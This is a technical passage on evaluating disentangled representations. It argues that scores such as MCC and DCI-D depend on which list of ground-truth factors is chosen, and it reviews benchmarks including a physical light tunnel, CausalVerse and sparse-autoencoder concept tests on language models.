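Every check so far compares a latent space with a list of factors that is assumed to be correct. For rendered images, these factors are the settings that the programmer chose for the rendering program. Another program could take different settings and draw exactly the same images. An encoder that recovered the second program's settings would be just as correct, but it could fail a test based on the first program's settings.

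### Equally good lists

A colour, for example, can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue, as on a screen, or by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness, as in many drawing programs. Red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to a hue of 20 degrees, a saturation of 0.75 and a brightness of 0.8. Halving only the brightness halves the red, green and blue values. Raising only the red to 1 changes the hue to 15 degrees, the saturation to 0.8 and the brightness to 1.

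Similarly, an object's position on a square tabletop can be given by coordinates along the edges or along the diagonals, and its orientation by an angle in degrees or by a cosine and a sine. The table shows the scores of an encoder that perfectly recovers one list of factors when it is tested against another list. These scores are for uncorrelated position coordinates with equal variances, evenly spread angles, and independent, evenly spread amounts of red, green and blue.

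| Codes | MCC against the same list | MCC against the other list |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the edges | 1 | 0.71 (diagonals) |
| Cosine and sine | 1 | 0.78 (angle in degrees) |
| Red, green and blue | 1 | 0.42 (hue, saturation and brightness) |

The first row reverses the results for two of the example encoders. If a researcher labels the images by their diagonal coordinates, the rotated encoder has an MCC and a DCI-D of 1, while the rescaled encoder's MCC drops to 0.71 and its DCI-D to 0.

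*DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023), a paper on training VAEs, calls the term "ground-truth factor" "unfortunate nomenclature" because it implies a single canonical set of factors. It argues that scoring a model against one fixed list judges it "too harshly" if it has learned another valid one. Some metrics penalise this less than others. DCI-D does not penalise an encoder for spreading colour over three codes or orientation over a cosine and a sine, but MIG is 0 for the cosine and sine of an evenly distributed angle.

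The choice of factor list matters less when a test accepts looser kinds of match. The two position lists differ by a rotation and a reflection, so a test that accepts any invertible linear mixture gives the same result for both. The colour lists differ by a nonlinear map, so linear R² depends on the list used, and only a test for a bijection gives the same result for both, except for greys, which have no hue. An encoder that has lost information fails with either list. The lossy encoder's linear R² is 1 and 0 for the edge coordinates, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the diagonals.

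### What could single out one list

Independence is one possible criterion for choosing the factors. If objects are spread evenly over a square table, their edge coordinates are independent but their diagonal coordinates are not, because at a corner one diagonal coordinate takes its most extreme value and the other must be 0. But this difference depends on the choice of an even spread over a square. In the round Gaussian cloud of the example encoders, both pairs of coordinates are independent. The criterion therefore favours whichever factors the programmer chose to vary when a benchmark includes every combination of them.

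Another criterion is to prefer factors that each affect as few things as possible. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this criterion to the parameters of physical systems, such as the strength of a spring. Suppose each of two parameters affects a different state variable, which makes two causal links. If a model instead uses half their sum and half their difference, each state variable depends on both new parameters, which makes four links.

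Baumgartner and colleagues prove that a model with no more links than the true system recovers the parameters, although they may be reordered and nonlinearly transformed. The main condition is that no parameter affects everything another parameter affects. They tested this on four simulated systems. Their model, which penalised links that depend on the system's current state, consistently reached a high MCC. Decoders without a penalty usually scored lower, although all the models reconstructed the motion about equally well.

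But the number of links depends on how the researcher describes the state. One of the systems is a particle with separate damping in the horizontal and vertical directions. If the researcher recorded its motion along the diagonals, each damping coefficient would affect both coordinates. Half the sum and half the difference of the coefficients would also each affect both. Each list would then need four links for the damping, so the researcher could not choose between them by counting links.

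A VAE's training loss also favours certain lists of factors. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, note that VAEs place images with similar pixels close together in the latent space. They argue that VAEs appear to recover the factors of standard benchmarks because pixel differences happen to increase with differences in those factors.

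Their counterexample resembles a chess piece that moves only between the centres of squares. Moving one square changes as many pixels as moving five, so pixel differences don't reveal the order of the positions. On such a dataset, leading VAE methods failed to separate the factors, but the same methods succeeded when Michlo and colleagues changed how the loss measures differences between images. A person could easily recognise the factors in both cases, so the failure came from the combination of loss and images.

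### Redundant factors

A list can also contain more factors than can vary freely. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R0(1 + α(T − T0))

V = IR

R0 is the resistance at the reference temperature T0, and α measures how strongly the material's resistance depends on temperature. With R0 = 100 ohms, T0 = 20 degrees and α = 0.004 per degree, the resistance at 45 degrees is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes requires 22 volts. Temperature and current therefore determine resistance and voltage. In general, d factors with k independent constraints have d − k degrees of freedom, which is 4 − 2 = 2 here.

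An encoder that outputs exactly T and I loses no information. Five of the six possible pairs are complete in this sense, as long as the current is not zero. The exception is temperature and resistance, which carry the same information and leave the current unknown.

DCI-D still penalises the complete encoder. With a flexible probe, the temperature code matters for temperature, resistance and voltage, and the current code matters for current and voltage. If the two codes are equally important for voltage, DCI-D is 0.35 against the list of four factors but 1 against the list (T, I). MCC, if it averages only matched pairs, fails to penalise an encoder that leaves out current. It is 1 both for the complete encoder and for one that outputs temperature and resistance.

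Joshi and colleagues tested R² and DCI-D with ten factors, one of them redundant. Leaving out the redundant factor did not lower either score when it was the cube of another factor, but lowered both when it depended on two others. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score can detect redundancy that involves several factors.

This conclusion is too strong for R². With enough data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any fixed formula, including V = IR. Even a linear probe explains 99 per cent of the variance in the circuit's voltage if resistance and current vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 50 per cent of their means. A linear probe does much worse when independent factors vary around zero, as they often do in synthetic tests, because their product is then uncorrelated with both of them. Reporting R² separately for each factor at least shows whether a low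 average comes from a redundant factor.

### Letting the use decide

One reply is that the intended use determines which factors count as the ground truth. Joshi and colleagues take this view of the circuit, where the right level of description "depends on the downstream task". A monitor for overheating needs the temperature, and a fuse needs the current. A robot with motors along the edges of a table needs edge coordinates, while one with diagonal motors needs diagonal coordinates.

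This is reasonable, but it means that a high score shows that an encoder suits a particular use, not that training discovered the one correct division of the world. The same encoder can be disentangled for one robot and entangled for the other. Training without labels also has no information about the use, so if the codes suit it, the data and the loss must have favoured the same factors as the user.

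The reply also weakens the case for separating factors during training, because a user who can name the factors may be able to label some examples and fit a map instead.

Identifiability theorems still hold when more than one list of factors could count as the ground truth, but "the true factors" then means "any list that satisfies the assumptions". If two lists satisfy them and produce the same data, they can differ only by the transformations that the theorem allows. For example, the LeJEPA theorem allows rotations. Edge and diagonal coordinates both meet its assumptions if the positions form a round Gaussian cloud and drift at equal rates.

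The researcher has to fix the intended use, the list of factors and the family of maps before computing any scores. Someone who tries ten lists and reports the best match has in effect fitted the list to the encoder.

### The light tunnel

The choice of ground-truth factors is less arbitrary for a machine with separate controls, because an experimenter can change each setting without changing the others. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used such a machine in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* to test whether published methods work on real measurements.

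The light tunnel is a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two rotatable polarizers, filters that dim the light depending on their relative angle. The five known factors are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarizers. Sensors also record the light at several points, the lamp's electric current and the two angles.

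Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain the factors by training a small network on 5,000 labelled images and testing it on 500 others. It reached an R² of 0.976 on one of their two datasets and 0.914 on the other. They also built a simulator that produces images and sensor readings from the same five settings, but without noise. If a method works on the simulated data and fails on the real data, a difference between the simulated and real data must have caused the failure.

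They tested one method from each of three families. The contrastive method, which Simon Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, compares images from different experimental conditions. It received 10,000 images with no intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, which shifted the average of one factor at a time. The time-series method was *CITRIS*, which learned from a sequence of 80,000 steps and a record of which factor the experimenters had overridden at each step. The table gives averages over five runs:

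| Method and score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| *CITRIS*: average R² for the assigned factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| *CITRIS*: highest R² for any other factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones. The researchers tried 54 combinations of settings on the real images, and none scored above 0.36 on average. They attribute the failure to noise, since the method assumes that the same factors always produce the same image. This is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out fine details, which could also explain the gap. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would separate the two causes.

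*CITRIS* failed on both kinds of data. The codes it assigned to a factor predicted that factor poorly, and some codes predicted a factor they were not supposed to contain. Fixing the assignment in advance did not help.

The multiview method takes two kinds of measurement and is designed to keep only the factors that affect both. Images depend on all five factors, while the current and the light readings near the lamp depend only on the three colours. The method recovered the colours fairly well, with an R² of 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue in runs with the main experiment's batch size and learning rate. In the same runs, R² was 0.64 for the second polarizer's angle, which the method should discard. The angle was correlated with the other factors, so this score doesn't prove that the method failed to discard it.

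When Gamella and colleagues paired the images with the sensor for one polarizer, R² for that polarizer's angle was only about 0.38. The encoder for the sensor readings had learned the angle, but the image encoder had not. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 for the angles when trained with labels, so it could learn them. The results on simulated data were similar. The method succeeded on the colours, even though the data there violate one of its assumptions (different colours can give similar sensor readings), and failed on the angles, where that assumption holds.

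The choice of factors may be part of the reason. How much light passes through both polarizers depends on the difference between their angles, and each angle on its own is visible mainly in a halo of reflections at the edge of the image. An encoder could therefore describe most of the pixels well without representing either angle. Gamella and colleagues speculate that the way the images encode the angles makes them hard to learn without labels. Also scoring the encoders on the difference between the angles would show whether they had learned that instead.

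According to the paper, "only a negative result is truly informative". A method meant for many settings should work on such a simple system, so failure suggests that it will also fail on harder ones, while success would not show that it works elsewhere. But a negative result doesn't show why the method failed. Only the contrastive method's failure points to the real images as the cause, because the other two methods also failed on the simulator. Those two could have failed because of an unsuitable network design or too little data. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the available software than about the theorems behind it.

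The test has other limits. The researchers themselves chose the statistical relations between the factors, so the test covers only how real equipment turns factors into measurements. They also tested only one method per family, selected partly because its code was available, so the results are weak evidence about each family as a whole.

### Realistic simulations

Simulators can provide many more factors than a small machine, though without real sensor noise. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, built 24 scenes in four domains: people in rooms, moving objects, robots and traffic. Most scenes have between 3 and about 100 known variables. On three image scenes, including a ball on a slope and a cylinder that compresses a spring, the average scores were:

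| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Chen and colleagues deliberately used data that violate some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change, for instance, needs images from more distinct conditions than the four available. When they generated a version of the spring scene with enough conditions, the method's MCC clearly improved. The contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed only to recover groups of factors, so a low MCC does not contradict their theory. On two video scenes, five other methods had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 and an R² between 0.49 and 0.65.

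Newer studies find the same gap between MCC and R². In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), which also uses CausalVerse, contrastive training gave an MCC of 0.36 and an R² of 0.92 in one comparison, and an MCC of 0.62 and an R² of 0.94 in another. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) tested models that predict the effects of actions in four simulated control tasks. A nonlinear decoder could recover much of the true state from every model, but the paper warns that this does not rule out mixing.

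A high R² with a low MCC is usually taken as a sign of mixing, but an encoder that had learned a different valid list of factors would also produce this result. The encoder for red, green and blue has an MCC of 0.42 against hue, saturation and brightness, although a flexible probe can recover all three. Redundancy may add to the problem, because the physical scenes in CausalVerse derive some variables from others by physical laws. Scoring the same codes against a few alternative lists, chosen in advance, would help separate these explanations. If the MCC is nearly 1 for one list, the encoder has learned that list.

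### Concepts in language models

Text has no rendering program whose settings could serve as factors, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and could make chosen concepts correlate in the training data.

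They fed the sentences to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

Disentanglement (DCI-D) and informativeness were high, so most features related to one concept and the features together predicted all four concepts. Completeness was low, and probes generally needed about ten features before their accuracy stopped improving. The high disentanglement may be partly due to the large number of features, which can inflate DCI-D even when individual features mix concepts.

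Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept at a time. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. They define selectivity as the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The table gives average selectivity for three types of autoencoder, trained on data with a low correlation of 0.1 between two concept values:

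| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

For a tense feature, the other concepts have nine values in total, so a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is 38 per cent as large as the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, it is 13 per cent as large.

The side effects arose because each feature affected several concepts by itself, not because features interacted. When the researchers changed two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1. Good separation in correlations therefore does not guarantee that a user can edit one concept alone.

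The evidence comes from simple artificial sentences and four concepts with fixed categories, and those categories may again not be the right ground-truth factors. Ten features for "science" could be fragments of one concept or could represent narrower topics such as physics and medicine, and completeness would be low either way. Repeating the test with sentences labelled by narrower topic would distinguish the two cases.
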